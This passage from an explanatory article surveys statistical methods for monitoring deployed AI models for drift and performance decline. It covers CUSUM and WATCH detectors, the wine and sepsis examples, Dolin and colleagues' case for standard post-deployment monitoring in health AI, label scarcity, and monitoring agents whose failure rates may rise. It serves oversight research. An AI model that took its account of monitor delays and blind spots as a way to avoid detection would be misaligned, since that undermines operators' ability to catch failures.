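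Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then giving them red ones. The CUSUM version had a median delay of 55 wines when the score was a neural network's prediction error. The delay fell to 29 when the score ignored quality and measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from that of the training wines. The fastest alarm came from a change in the inputs, which a robust model might handle without retraining. In some runs, the evidence stopped growing after several hundred red wines because those wines had become part of the comparison group.

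*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to past observations that resemble the current inputs, to avoid alarms at harmless changes. In a simulation presented as a model predicting sepsis, the detector adapted when patients became somewhat younger, a group the model already handled well. It raised an alarm when patients became much older than those in the training data, and when the relationship between age and risk changed. A second detector that monitored only the inputs helped distinguish the last two cases. The guarantee depends on the weights being right, but they are estimates.

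### Should such guarantees be standard?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that medical AI needs monitoring with explicit error rates. They cite a review that found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Existing checks are often manual and occasional, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance. If the error rate is stated, a regulator can also verify it, and a company will find it harder to dismiss an inconvenient alarm as noise.

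They propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, and finally which patients the fall affects. They reject conformal methods partly because correlations over time and between hospitals violate exchangeability. But their tests assume i.i.d. data within each period, and their proposal does not cover language models or agents.

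Valid methods detect changes more slowly. In the 5 percent example, the CUSUM-style guarantee more than doubles the delay, although the Shiryaev–Roberts version removes most of the increase. The extra delay seems acceptable when the alternative is a threshold with an unknown false alarm rate. It is less acceptable for an agent that can do serious damage in a day, where an operator might reasonably accept many more false alarms in exchange for faster detection.

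Scarce labels are a bigger obstacle. If people can check only one decision in ten, chosen at random, the 446 decisions become 4,460, or about three months at 50 a day. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative cases, or using substitutes such as laboratory results, but warn that substitutes can also become less reliable. Rates calculated from a model's output alone need no labels, but can miss a loss of accuracy. Li combines a cheap judge on every item with an expensive one on a sample. The complete system, including the human-labelled examples, can cost about 64 percent as much as using the expensive judge on everything. A version that costs 21 percent as much has weaker detection.

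The objection about harmless change applies mainly to tests for any change. An agent can learn useful things without violating a claim about harm, such as the 5 percent limit on failures. But its failure rate could also rise from 1 to 4 percent without exceeding that limit, so the operator has to set the limit close to the rate that testing can support.
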